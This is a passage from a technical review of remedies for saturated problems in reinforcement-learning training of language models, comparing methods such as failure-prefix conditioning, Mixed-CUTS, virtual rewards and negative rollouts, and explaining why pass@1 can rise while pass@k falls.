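Adding the unsaturated MATH problems to the failure prefixes lowered the average from 44.5 to 42.3 percent, even though the unsaturated problems on their own did no harm. Kim and colleagues suggest that many of these problems become saturated during training and then contribute little, but they leave the question open.

Dilution would account for most of the drop, since failure prefixes made up 43 percent of the combined set. If a run's gain reflects the share of updates on each kind of problem, the expected average is 0.43 × 44.5 + 0.57 × 41.7, or 42.9 percent. The remaining difference of 0.6 points could easily be chance.

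The unsaturated problems raised accuracy by only 1.1 points, compared with 3.4 for the new medium-difficulty problems. The model's 82.6 percent accuracy on the whole set implies an average pass rate of about 0.56 on the unsaturated problems. It probably solved some of them almost never and others almost always, but many must have produced groups with mixed rewards. Mixed rewards alone are evidently not enough for the larger gain, and part of the benefit of failure prefixes may come from practice in recovering from mistakes.

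Problem difficulty also seems to affect which features training strengthens inside a model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into recognizable features, to track changes in Qwen models during training. Easy problems mainly strengthened features for basic computation and for answering directly, and weakened features for deliberate reasoning. Medium-difficulty problems strengthened features for both computation and multi-step reasoning. The easy problems in that study still produced some failures, so they had a learning signal. A failure prefix may change what an easy problem trains, since answering directly no longer works when the reasoning so far is wrong, but the study did not test prefixes.

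#### The cost of finding the prefixes

The full procedure takes 960,000 rollouts to answer 7,500 problems 128 times each, and another 618,000 to test nine prefixes for each of 2,147 problems. The best version of the model had trained for 600 steps with 160 rollouts each, or at most 96,000 rollouts. Preparing the training set therefore took at least 16 times as many rollouts as training on it, although a rollout takes less compute when the model isn't also trained on it.

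Kim and colleagues describe ways to use fewer tokens. One is to sample 16 answers to each problem, continue sampling only if all 16 are correct, and stop at the first failure. This reduces the tokens needed to find failures from 3.32 to 0.64 billion. Testing fewer prefixes, with eight completions each, reduces the tokens needed to choose among them from 1.94 to 0.11 billion, and the fixed cut needs none. Finding new problems of medium difficulty also takes compute, because each candidate needed 32 rollouts and most presumably fell outside the range.

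Prefixes also go out of date. Training beyond 600 steps on the same prefixes brought no further improvement, so Kim and colleagues sampled 128 new answers to every MATH problem from the model at step 600. They found 2,124 problems, almost as many as before, with 121 to 127 correct answers, and took new prefixes from these. Another 600 steps raised the average by 0.5 points to 45.0 percent with prefixes chosen by pass rate, and by 0.3 points to 44.8 percent with the fixed cut. These gains are too small to show that repeating the procedure helps, especially as they compare the best checkpoints of each run.

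### Restarting agents before or after a mistake

All these results come from one small model solving mathematics problems. *MiRL* (Tian, Khan and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to agents that work by typing shell commands. Qwen3.5-4B attempted 2,017 tasks while a stronger model flagged its wrong steps and corrected them so the attempt could continue. Eight kinds of recurring mistake, such as false claims about tests, accounted for 52 percent of the 12,746 wrong steps.

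Training then started from the point just before one of these mistakes. A rollout earned a reward only if it passed the tests and a separate language model judged that it had avoided the mistake. The agent practised avoiding an error, whereas Kim and colleagues' model started after the error had been made.

Restarting an agent is harder than restarting a written solution because the files and programs on the computer must be in the same state as before. Tian and colleagues repeated all the earlier commands on a fresh system and kept a starting point only if every command gave exactly the same output. Of 640 starting points, 219 passed.

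Restarting near a mistake added 7.9 points on Terminal-Bench Lite, a set of 100 shell tasks, bringing the trained agent to 51.8 percent. TMax-4B, an agent trained from the same base model with almost three times as many rollouts, scored 47.4 percent. Tian and colleagues had used Terminal-Bench Lite to choose their final checkpoint, which favours their agent. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which they had not used this way, their agent scored 21.3 percent and TMax-4B a close 20.6 percent. The experiment supports restarting near a mistake, but it gives little evidence about tasks a model has already mastered, because the agent still failed about half the tasks in the easier benchmark.

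*ReTerm* (2026) has agents practise recovering from the state a failed attempt left the computer in. It stores these states in a queue, so recovery training can continue when a new batch contains few or no failures. This would suit saturated tasks, because ordinary training supplies the failures without a separate search. But stored failures become less like the current model's mistakes the longer they stay in the queue.

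### Provoking failures with less likely words

*Too Correct to Learn* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) changes how the model samples its answers. Its operator, Constrained Uniform Top-K Sampling (CUTS), takes the five most likely next tokens, drops any with a probability below 0.03, and chooses among the rest with equal probability. If none remain, it chooses among all five. The first five tokens of each answer come from ordinary sampling, to give the answer a sensible start.

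Suppose the five most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01. Three pass the threshold, and CUTS picks each of them a third of the time. This raises the chance of picking something other than the most likely token from 10 to 67 percent. If an answer has ten such positions, ordinary sampling picks the most likely token at all ten in 35 percent of answers, while CUTS does so in about one in 59,000. But when one token has a probability above 0.97, CUTS always picks it, which makes it less varied than ordinary sampling at that position.

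Training on CUTS answers alone would take the model far from its usual behaviour. The full method, Mixed-CUTS, therefore draws eight of the 16 answers in each group by ordinary sampling and the other eight with CUTS, then computes the advantages over all 16. Unlike failure-prefix conditioning, it needs no preliminary sampling.

#### Why the rewards vary again

For two halves of equal size, the variance of the rewards in the whole group is

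σ² = ½(σ²ₛ + σ²_c) + ¼(μₛ − μ_c)²

where μₛ and σ²ₛ are the mean and variance of the rewards in the ordinary half, and μ_c and σ²_c those in the CUTS half. If all eight ordinary answers are correct, μₛ is 1 and σ²ₛ is 0. If six of the eight CUTS answers are correct, μ_c is 0.75 and σ²_c is 0.1875. The group's variance is then 0.109, the same as for any other group with 14 correct answers out of 16. Each correct answer gets an advantage of +0.38 and each wrong one −2.65.

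Liang and colleagues go further and claim that, "even when all solutions are correct", the contrast between ordinary and CUTS answers restores an informative gradient. This is impossible with a reward of 0 or 1, because all the answers in a group of 16 correct ones get an advantage of zero, however much they differ. The small KL penalty in training still acts on such a group, but it doesn't reward variety.

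The proof in the paper's appendix assumes that some CUTS answers fail. It concludes that CUTS must have a different average reward from ordinary sampling because it produces different answers, but different answers can all be correct. Mixed-CUTS therefore restores the signal on a saturated problem only when it makes the model fail.

In the example, the advantages of the eight ordinary answers add up to +3.02 and those of the eight CUTS answers to −3.02, so on balance the update favours the model's usual choices over less likely ones. An unusual token that appears mainly in correct answers can still become more likely, but it gets no extra reward for being unusual. Yet Liang and colleagues report that entropy grew steadily under Mixed-CUTS, while under plain GRPO it stayed between about 0.20 and 0.25. The growth may come from harder problems, where CUTS sometimes finds a correct solution that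 ordinary sampling misses. In such a group, the advantages of the CUTS answers add up to a positive number.

#### The off-policy bias

The policy gradient is correct on average only if the answers come from the model being trained. When they come from another distribution, the algorithm has to reweight them, which is called importance sampling. If the model would sample a token with probability 0.05 and CUTS samples it with probability 1/3, the correct weight is 0.05 divided by 1/3, or 0.15. If the model would sample the token with probability 0.90 and CUTS still samples it with probability 1/3, the correct weight is 2.7. Mixed-CUTS leaves out this correction and starts both tokens at a weight of 1, so the unlikely token counts almost seven times as much as it should and the likely token counts too little.

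Liang and colleagues argue that the bias stays small because CUTS picks only from the five most likely tokens, excludes those with a probability below 0.03, and keeps PPO's clipping. The two token restrictions limit the error at each position, though errors can build up over a long answer. Clipping doesn't correct the weights, because the ratio it limits starts at 1 however the system chose the token. They acknowledge that the long-term effect of the mismatch is unknown.

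Two other projects found that such mismatches matter in practice. *REX-RAG* (2025), which trains models to answer questions by searching documents, inserts exploratory text into failed attempts. According to its analysis, the inserted text counts too much without reweighting, so tokens in successful attempts can crowd out the alternatives. Removing both the reweighting and a filter for poor attempts lowered performance by 9.6 percent, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of the reweighting.

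*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on one of DeepSeek's large open models, describes instability when sampling excludes unlikely tokens but the update still allows for them. DeepSeek's researchers fixed this by applying the same exclusions during the update. That would not be enough for CUTS, which also changes the probabilities of the tokens it keeps. The researchers also discard wrong answers that the current model would be very unlikely to give, because they think a model benefits most from its own mistakes. Failure-prefix conditioning fits this reasoning better than CUTS does, since the model itself wrote both the wrong beginning and the continuation.

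#### Results on harder benchmarks

Liang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on MATH, with the models' long "thinking" mode switched off. These are the scores of the 4-billion-parameter model for single answers:

| Benchmark | Base model | GRPO | Mixed-CUTS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 82.5% | 86.4% | 90.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 24.2% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 21.5% | 26.6% | 41.7% |
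| AMC | 61.3% | 68.9% | 76.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 45.3% | 48.1% | 50.1% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 63.8% | 68.6% | 69.7% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level, many subjects) | 33.1% | 40.0% | 41.3% |

The gains over GRPO are large on competition mathematics but only one or two points on the three other benchmarks. The 1.7-billion-parameter model improved less on AIME 2025 than the larger model, from 22.8 percent with GRPO to 28.1 percent. The larger model's pass@16 on AIME 2025 also rose, from 57.9 to 71.9 percent.

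Part of the improvement may come from longer answers. Answers levelled off at around 1,200 tokens under GRPO but reached more than 1,800 under Mixed-CUTS. Before this training, the 4-billion-parameter model already scored 42.1 percent on AIME 2025 with its thinking mode on, about the same as it scored with thinking mode off after Mixed-CUTS training. Training may therefore have brought out a way of reasoning the model already had.

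The method's advantage also depends on its settings. Liang and colleagues varied them on AIME 2025, and the ones used for their main results gave the highest single-answer score there, so the 15-point gain over GRPO is probably somewhat inflated. For the larger model, the method beat GRPO by at least 8 points with every setting they tried. For the smaller model, it scored slightly below GRPO when they lowered the probability threshold to 0.01 or chose among nine tokens instead of five.

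Harder training problems made a bigger difference than the new sampling method, Mixed-CUTS. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 54.1 percent on AIME 2025 after training on DAPO's problem set with plain GRPO, compared with 41.7 percent after training on MATH with Mixed-CUTS. Adding Mixed-CUTS to training on DAPO's problems raised the score by only 1.9 points. This is what one would expect if the method mainly makes up for a lack of failures, and it suggests that a developer with suitable harder problems should use those first.

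None of these runs tests saturated problems alone, because the MATH training set also contains problems the models often failed. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) later trained only on problems answered correctly in all eight attempts. Mixed-CUTS beat GRPO on the smaller Qwen3 model but not on the larger one, and asking the model for wrong solutions worked better on both.

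## Scoring correct answers against one another, and how the remedies compare

Failure prefixes and less likely words both recover a signal by making the model fail. Other methods keep the same answers and change how the algorithm scores them. When all eight answers to a problem are correct, the checker gives them all the same score, so a useful new score must use other information, and some of these methods have very little of it.

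### Virtual rewards

He and colleagues designed AVSPO (Adaptive Virtual Sample Policy Optimization) to give unanimous groups an advantage. It adds K invented rewards to a group's list before computing the mean and standard deviation. No answers belong to these rewards, so they affect the update only by changing the advantages of the real answers. For an all-correct group they are spaced evenly below 1:

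vₖ = 1 − k/(K + 1), for k = 1, …, K

For an all-wrong group, they are positive and at most 0.1. K grows with the square root of the Advantage Collapse Rate, the share of unanimous groups in the batch. AVSPO acts only when that share is above a threshold, which starts at 0.5 and shifts during training.

Suppose each group has eight answers and 40 percent of groups are unanimous when AVSPO acts. K is then 6, so an all-correct group gets six virtual rewards, from 6/7 down to 1/7. The 14 rewards have a mean of 0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.29, which gives each correct answer an advantage of +0.73. In an all-wrong group, each answer gets −0.73. The virtual rewards there are tiny, but the advantage is just as large because dividing by the standard deviation removes their scale.

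Every correct answer gets the same advantage, so AVSPO adds no information about which one is better. It does use a fact that GRPO throws away, namely that all eight answers passed. The identity pS₊ + (1 − p)S₋ = 0, which relates the average directions of correct and incorrect answers, shows how little this fact is worth on a saturated problem. Rearranged, it reads

S₊ = (1 − p)(S₊ − S₋)

At a pass rate of 0.97, an all-correct group with advantages of +0.73 therefore moves the model by about 0.02 (0.73 × 0.03) times the contrast between correct and incorrect answers. An ordinary group with one failure in eight moves it by 0.33 times the contrast, fifteen times as far. But if the directions of all answers vary equally, the ordinary group's update is only about a third noisier.

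In He and colleagues' experiments, AVSPO nevertheless beat GRPO by an average of 3.7 to 6.1 points over seven benchmarks, depending on the model. On MATH, the 7-billion-parameter maths model scored 74.1 percent with AVSPO, 65.0 with GRPO and 68.3 with dynamic sampling.

Some of these results are hard to interpret. GRPO lowered the same model's GSM8K score from 86.3 to 65.3 percent, and AVSPO lowered it to 69.7. Five of the six models solved fewer GSM8K problems after AVSPO than before any training, so part of the method's lead over GRPO comes from lowering scores less. The choice of virtual rewards also made a surprising difference. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, random values gave 62.1 percent on MATH, a fixed value of one half gave 63.5, and even spacing gave 67.2. This is surprising because all three schemes give every answer in a unanimous group the same advantage, and can differ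 only in how large that advantage is and how often they apply it.

### Rewarding unanimous success token by token

RL-ZVP (reinforcement learning with zero-variance prompts) comes from Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*. It treats mixed groups exactly as GRPO does. In an all-correct group, a token gets the advantage

A = αH

where H is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution at that point and α is usually 0.1. In an all-wrong group, the advantage is −α(H_max − H), where H_max is the highest entropy in that answer. If the model was choosing between two equally likely tokens in a correct answer, the chosen one gets +0.069. After a 99-to-1 split the chosen token gets only +0.006. The idea is to reinforce the points where the reasoning could have branched and mostly ignore routine text.

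Entropy adds information to the checker's verdict, but it doesn't show which branch was better. The entropy H depends only on the text before a token, so it is the same whichever token the model picks. Averaged over all the tokens the model could have picked, the weighted push is therefore zero, as it is without the weighting. Entropy determines where in an answer the model changes most, but the direction of the change still comes only from the fact that the whole group succeeded.

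Le and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH and an 8-billion-parameter model on DAPO's harder problems. RL-ZVP beat GRPO on six maths benchmarks by an average of 2.8 points on the smaller model and 5.2 on the larger. The larger model solved fewer than 5 percent of its problems per batch at first, so early in that run nearly all the unanimous groups were failures. The smaller model is more relevant to saturation, and there they tested the parts separately:

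| Version | Average on Minerva, AMC and MATH-500 |
| --- | --- |
| GRPO | 46.8% |
| Full RL-ZVP | 49.9% |
| All-correct groups only | 47.8% |
| All-wrong groups only | 47.3% |
| Advantages of +1 and −1, without entropy | 46.9% |

Using all-correct groups alone added about one point. Le and colleagues conclude from the last row that entropy weighting is essential, but that version also used much larger advantages. Its advantage of +1 is more than fourteen times what RL-ZVP gives to a token chosen from two equally likely ones. Size clearly matters, since raising α from 0.1 to 0.3 with entropy weighting in place lowered the average to 45.8 percent, below plain GRPO. A constant advantage of 0.07 would have been a fairer comparison.

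### Ranking the correct answers

Correct answers can differ in clarity, completeness and the soundness of their steps. In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) of ETH Zurich tested whether a model improves if it learns to prefer the better ones. They sampled eight answers per problem from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, kept the problems where all eight were correct, and ranked those answers in one of two main ways. In self-judging, the model compares every pair of its own answers, and an answer's score is the share of comparisons it wins. The other method ranks answers by average token entropy, lowest first.

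They did not use reinforcement learning, but trained on the fixed set of ranked answers. One of their methods, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), makes the top answer more likely relative to the bottom one while limiting drift from the starting model. The other, σ-RRHF, uses the whole ranking and minimizes the loss

L = −log π(y_best | x) + λ Σ w(rⱼ − rᵢ) · max(0, qᵢ − qⱼ)

The first term trains the model to imitate the top-ranked answer. The sum runs over pairs in which answer j has a higher quality score r than answer i. It adds a penalty when the model gives the worse answer a higher average log-probability per token, q, than the better one. The weight w rises from one half towards 1 as the gap in quality grows, and λ sets the importance of the ranking.

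#### Long sums

The first task was to add and subtract 6 to 10 numbers of 6 to 10 digits each. The base model answered 10.6 percent of the test questions correctly in one attempt. Training it simply to imitate its own correct answers to saturated problems raised this to 19.4 percent. σ-RRHF reached 21.2 percent with self-judging and 29.3 percent with low-entropy ranking. Low-entropy ranking also raised the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts from 51.5 to 61.8 percent. Training on easier problems, with 3 to 6 numbers of 3 to 6 digits each, still raised single-attempt accuracy to 22.4 percent.

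These gains are real, but many of the sums were probably not saturated. The model's average pass rate was 56 percent on sums with six terms and six digits and lower on all longer ones. Hiss and colleagues looked for features that made some of the six-term sums easier than others and found none that mattered. If every six-term sum had a pass rate of 56 percent, the model would still answer about 1 percent of them correctly eight times in a row by luck. Training a model to imitate correct answers to problems it sometimes gets wrong is an ordinary way to improve it.

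#### Word problems and the quality of the judge

The results were less consistent on GSM8K, where 2,302 training questions passed the filter. The base model scored 67.8 percent on the test questions, and imitation without ranking brought it to 68.1. The table shows the scores after training on rankings from four sources:

| Source of the ranking | DPO | σ-RRHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A larger model, Qwen3-30B | 75.5% | 70.3% |
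| Low entropy | 71.2% | 70.5% |
| Random order | 67.7% | 64.6% |
| The model itself | 69.3% | 55.4% |

With σ-RRHF, ranking answers at random lowered performance by about 3 points, while using the model's own judgments lowered it by more than 12. Those judgments had a rank correlation of −0.20 with the larger model's, so the model tended to prefer answers that the larger model marked down. Self-judging hurt DPO less, perhaps because DPO uses only the top and bottom answers and stays closer to the starting model.

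Low entropy correlated fairly well with the larger model's judgements (0.56), although it needs no judge. Hiss and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes models more certain, so favouring low-entropy answers moves a base model in the same direction. That would also explain why low-entropy ranking failed on the instruction-tuned model, where using it with DPO lowered GSM8K accuracy from 84.3 to 82.1 percent. Even the larger judge added only 0.1 points there. The large gain on the base model may therefore have come from skills that instruction tuning supplies anyway.

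#### Ranking inside GRPO

A ranking can also serve as a reward during reinforcement learning. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images. A separate language model read all the correct answers in a group together and sorted them into tiers. Each answer earned one point for every correct answer in a lower tier and half a point for every tie, and this total was divided by the number of comparisons. The method then subtracted the average score, so the ranking redistributed reward among the correct answers without raising their total.

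If the judge ranks four correct answers with A first, B and C tied, and D last, their scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which add +0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5 to the checker's reward of 1. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. This restores the training signal to full strength, but all of it comes from the judge. As with length penalties, giving the ranking a smaller weight would leave these advantages unchanged, so a slight difference in style can affect the model as much as a serious flaw in the reasoning.

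Ranking the answers together gave more consistent rewards than scoring them one at a time. When Jia and colleagues repeated the scoring four times on the same answers, the variance of the rewards was 0.016 with ranking and 0.026 with separate scores. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) takes a similar approach but trains a dedicated model to rank a list of answers, with every correct answer above every incorrect one.

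Ranking raised accuracy on five benchmarks to 55.9 percent, from 53.6 percent with ordinary RLVR. The gain was larger when only answers whose reasoning supported their conclusion were counted. That score rose from 47.4 to 54.7 percent, whereas ordinary RLVR left it unchanged from before training. But a judge model decided which answers counted, so this score reflects much the same qualities that the training rewarded. The model also got about half the questions wrong, and the study did not isolate groups in which every answer was correct.

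### The head-to-head study

Different models, problems and benchmarks make it hard to compare the remedies from their own papers. In September 2026, Yang and colleagues tested a range of them under the same conditions. They used Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B with thinking mode off, and about 4,300 MATH problems that the model had solved eight times out of eight. Training ran for two passes through the data, with groups of eight and answers of at most 4,096 tokens. The interventions acted at four levels:

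- Data: adding irrelevant information to each problem, or rephrasing it.
- Rollouts: raising the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.5, or replacing two of the eight rollouts with deliberately wrong solutions ("negative rollouts").
- Rewards: adding a score from a reward model, or from a judge that rated either the quality of the reasoning or how much an answer's approach differed from the others in its group.
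- Advantages: adding two or three zeros to the group's rewards when computing the advantages ("zero-padding").

Yang and colleagues also tested Mixed-CUTS, which samples half of each group from flattened token probabilities. In addition, they tested supervised training on solutions by the larger Qwen3-8B. The next table gives average scores over eight benchmarks. The maths columns average only the four maths benchmarks (MATH-500, Minerva, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025). The other four benchmarks cover science questions, general reasoning and instruction following.

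| Training | 1.7B, all eight | 1.7B, maths | 4B, all eight | 4B, maths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.15 | 24.6 | 35.76 | 31.0 |
| GRPO | 28.93 | 26.5 | 38.74 | 38.9 |
| Supervised | 27.51 | 23.3 | 35.62 | 30.3 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 27.62 | 26.0 | 37.61 | 36.2 |
| Mixed-CUTS | 30.91 | 27.2 | 36.79 | 32.2 |
| Irrelevant information | 28.05 | 25.6 | 39.26 | 37.4 |
| Rephrasing | 27.41 | 25.3 | 37.35 | 34.6 |
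| Higher temperature | 29.74 | 27.5 | 38.05 | 34.4 |
| Negative rollouts | 31.53 | 29.5 | 41.22 | 38.8 |
| Reward model | 29.62 | 27.2 | 40.24 | 37.5 |
| Reasoning quality | 30.01 | 27.4 | 38.23 | 36.7 |
| Difference of approach | 27.97 | 24.6 | 35.11 | 29.5 |
| Two zeros | 29.15 | 26.5 | 32.90 | 27.1 |
| Three zeros | 30.70 | 27.8 | 35.87 | 33.3 |

Negative rollouts had the best overall average on both models, 2.6 points above GRPO on the smaller one and 2.5 on the larger. The result on the smaller model is solid because, over three runs with different random seeds, GRPO averaged 29.4 and negative rollouts 32.0, with standard deviations of about half a point. By the same measure, higher temperature, the reward model and the reasoning judge can't be distinguished from GRPO on that model.

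The larger model's gain, by contrast, came entirely from the non-maths benchmarks, and almost half of it came from one of them, the science test GPQA. GRPO had lowered the GPQA score from 38.9 to 31.3 percent, and negative rollouts brought it to 40.4. On the four maths benchmarks, negative rollouts scored 38.8 and plain GRPO 38.9, and none of the other interventions did better. So the study doesn't show that training the 4-billion-parameter model with deliberate mistakes on solved maths problems improves its maths more than GRPO does.

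In all-correct groups, GRPO rescales scores from judges and reward models just as it rescales a ranking, so noise counts as much as real differences. Consistent with this, the trained reward model did better than the general-purpose judge on the larger model, and rewarding differences in approach left both models slightly below their starting averages.

#### What makes a wrong answer useful

A negative rollout adds new information in the form of a worked example of what to avoid. To produce one, the model writes the whole solution itself, with an extra instruction to solve the problem like a student with one specific, plausible misconception and to end with a wrong answer. If two of eight answers are negative rollouts and the other six are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73.

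Yang and colleagues compared this with two cheaper ways to obtain wrong answers. One takes a correct solution and changes only its final answer. The other gives the model the start of a solution and has it continue to a wrong answer chosen in advance. All three restore the variation in rewards, but their averages differ widely:

| Wrong answers | 1.7B | 4B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (GRPO) | 28.93 | 38.74 |
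| Correct solution with the final answer changed | 27.70 | 33.38 |
| Continuation towards a chosen wrong answer | 30.29 | 37.31 |
| Whole solution based on a misconception | 31.53 | 41.22 |

The first method fails because GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Each token in the altered copy, which is marked wrong, gets −1.73, including the sound reasoning it shares with the original. If the original is also in the group, that reasoning receives both +0.58 and −1.73, so the model learns to avoid it. The larger model's score on AIME 2025 fell from 13.1 percent before training to 4.0 percent after.

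Even so, this version averaged 42.6 on the larger model's four non-maths benchmarks, compared with 43.6 for the misconceptions and 38.6 for GRPO. Much of the non-maths gain therefore doesn't depend on a meaningful mistake. Using coherent wrong solutions seems mainly to avoid the harm that badly made ones do to maths performance.

A deliberate misconception may also differ from the errors a model makes on its own. The head-to-head study doesn't include failure-prefix conditioning, which uses the model's own errors, so there is no direct comparison between the two kinds of error.

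#### Partly saturated data and other models

In practice, a training set contains both solved and unsolved problems, so Yang and colleagues varied the saturated share and applied negative rollouts only to the saturated problems. Their method's average score was 1.8 to 3.1 points higher than GRPO's at every share they tested. At a share of 40 percent, it averaged 39.8, compared with 38.0 for GRPO. The gain on AIME 2025 at 80 percent saturation was much larger, from 15.2 to 30.2 percent, partly because the GRPO baseline was unusually low. GRPO had reached 27.4 percent on fully saturated data.

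They also let the saturated set grow during training. Every ten steps, the current model answered each remaining problem eight times, and the problems it solved every time were added to the set. By step 80, the set had gained 443 problems, and accuracy on AIME 2025 had risen from 22.1 to 32.7 percent. They report no matching run without the additions, so it is unclear how much the additions contributed.

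On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from a different family, negative rollouts averaged 25.6 and GRPO 25.0. This 0.6-point gap is about the size of the variation between repeated runs on the small Qwen model. Negative rollouts scored higher on some benchmarks but five points lower on instruction following.

### Why plain GRPO improved on solved problems

GRPO should learn nothing from problems whose answers are all correct, yet it raised the larger model's maths average from 31.0 to 38.9. The main reason is that eight successes don't prove a pass rate of 1. A problem with a pass rate of 0.97 passes the filter 78 percent of the time. If it does, the next group of eight still has a 22 percent chance of containing a failure:

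1 − 0.97⁸ ≈ 0.22

If every problem in the set had that pass rate, a batch of 128 would include about 28 mixed groups, and the two passes through the data would include almost 1,900.

However, mixed groups alone don't explain the size of the gain. Kim and colleagues' saturated problems also produced plenty of mixed groups, but ordinary training improved their model, which already reasoned at length, by only 0.1 points. With thinking mode off, Qwen3-4B had more ability to recover. In Liang and colleagues' tests, its AIME 2025 score was about twice as high with the mode on. A few failures may be enough to bring out an ability the model already has.

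### Two results that conflict

#### Mixed-CUTS on the larger model

In its original paper, Mixed-CUTS raised the 4-billion-parameter model's AIME 2025 score 15 points above GRPO. In the retest it finished almost 17 points below. The setups differed in several ways:

| | Liang and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training problems | All of MATH | Only those solved 8 times out of 8 |
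| Group size | 16 | 8 |
| Longest answer, 1.7B | 5,000 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Longest answer, 4B | 12,000 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| AIME 2025, 1.7B: GRPO, then Mixed-CUTS | 22.8%, 28.1% | 9.2%, 12.8% |
| AIME 2025, 4B: GRPO, then Mixed-CUTS | 26.6%, 41.7% | 27.4%, 10.7% |

The limit on answer length is a plausible cause of the different results. For the smaller model, the limit was nearly the same in both studies, and Mixed-CUTS beat GRPO both times. For the larger model, the retest used a limit one third as long, and GRPO beat Mixed-CUTS. In the first study, Mixed-CUTS had improved the larger model but made its answers about 50% longer, and a tight limit makes long solutions fail.

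The choice of problems probably matters too. Less likely words can uncover correct answers to hard problems, but on solved problems they can only add failures. Yang and colleagues changed the length, the problems and the group size together, so their result doesn't show how much each change mattered. It does show that training on saturated data doesn't always produce the method's large gain. Training Llama with Mixed-CUTS lowered its average score from 23.0 to 17.4. Its GPQA score was 3 percent, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that many answers had become unreadable.

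#### Zero-padding and virtual rewards

Zero-padding is almost the same operation as AVSPO. With k zeros added to G correct answers, each answer's advantage is

A₊ = √(k(G + k − 1) / (G(G + k)))

For groups of eight, this gives +0.33 with one zero, +0.47 with two, +0.58 with three and +0.97 with eight. AVSPO's +0.73 falls within that range, and AVSPO beat GRPO on all six models it was tested on. But on Qwen3-4B, every version of zero-padding did worse than GRPO, averaging 36.6 with one zero, 32.9 with two, 35.9 with three and 32.4 with eight. The averages don't fall steadily as zeros are added, which suggests that these runs vary a good deal by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why all of them did worse than GRPO.

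Differences in the training problems probably explain most of the disagreement. AVSPO was tested on problems of medium difficulty, where 60 percent of groups were mixed under GRPO and gave the update a clear direction. Its virtual rewards also applied to all-wrong groups, which accounted for more of the benefit than all-correct groups did. Zero-padding was applied to problems chosen because the model always solved them. If their pass rates were around 0.97, nearly four fifths of the groups were all-correct, and the advantages from those groups contributed mostly noise. AVSPO can also switch itself off when few groups are unanimous.

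The smaller model gained 1.8 points from three zeros, or 1.3 measured against GRPO's average over three seeds. It probably had a lower pass rate on its problems than the larger model had on its own problems, which would make eight passing answers more informative. This is a guess, because Yang and colleagues didn't measure those pass rates beyond the first eight attempts.

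## Why first-try accuracy rises while success over many tries falls

Researchers mostly judge training methods by pass@1, the accuracy of a single answer. A model's pass@1 can rise while the model loses the ability to solve some problems even in hundreds of attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Their result contributed to a dispute about whether RLVR teaches a model anything new or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do.

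### The crossover between base and trained models

Yue and colleagues compared models before RLVR (the base models) and after it by giving each one up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. When each model had one attempt per problem (k = 1), the trained models solved more problems. As k grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then solved more. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and maths questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128.

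A separate run shows how the gap develops. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
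| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Pass@256 fell even on the training problems. On the test problems, the first 150 steps raised pass@1 by 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. At 128 problems per step, the model had gone through the training set almost ten times by step 150, so the drop in pass@256 came mainly from repeating problems it had seen many times.

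Test pass@256 varied little across the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared, from 67.0 to 69.7 percent, with GRPO measured at step 150. Three of the six matched the base model or slightly exceeded it, so the base model doesn't always overtake the trained model by k = 256 in a short run. DAPO, which uses dynamic sampling, had the highest pass@1 on the training problems and the lowest pass@256 on the test problems.

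The individual problems show the same loss. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a block of programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model missed.

### How the average hides the loss

Two problems are enough to reproduce the crossover. Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another 5 percent of the time. Training raises the first pass rate from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowers the second from 0.05 to 0.005. The average chance of at least one success then changes as follows:

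| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.275 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

With one attempt, the gain of 0.4 on the first problem far outweighs the loss of 0.045 on the second. With 64 attempts, both models are practically certain to solve the first problem, so they differ only on the second, where the chance of success has dropped from 0.96 to 0.27. With many more attempts, this gap shrinks because a pass rate of 0.005 is still above zero, and after 1,000 attempts the gap has almost closed.

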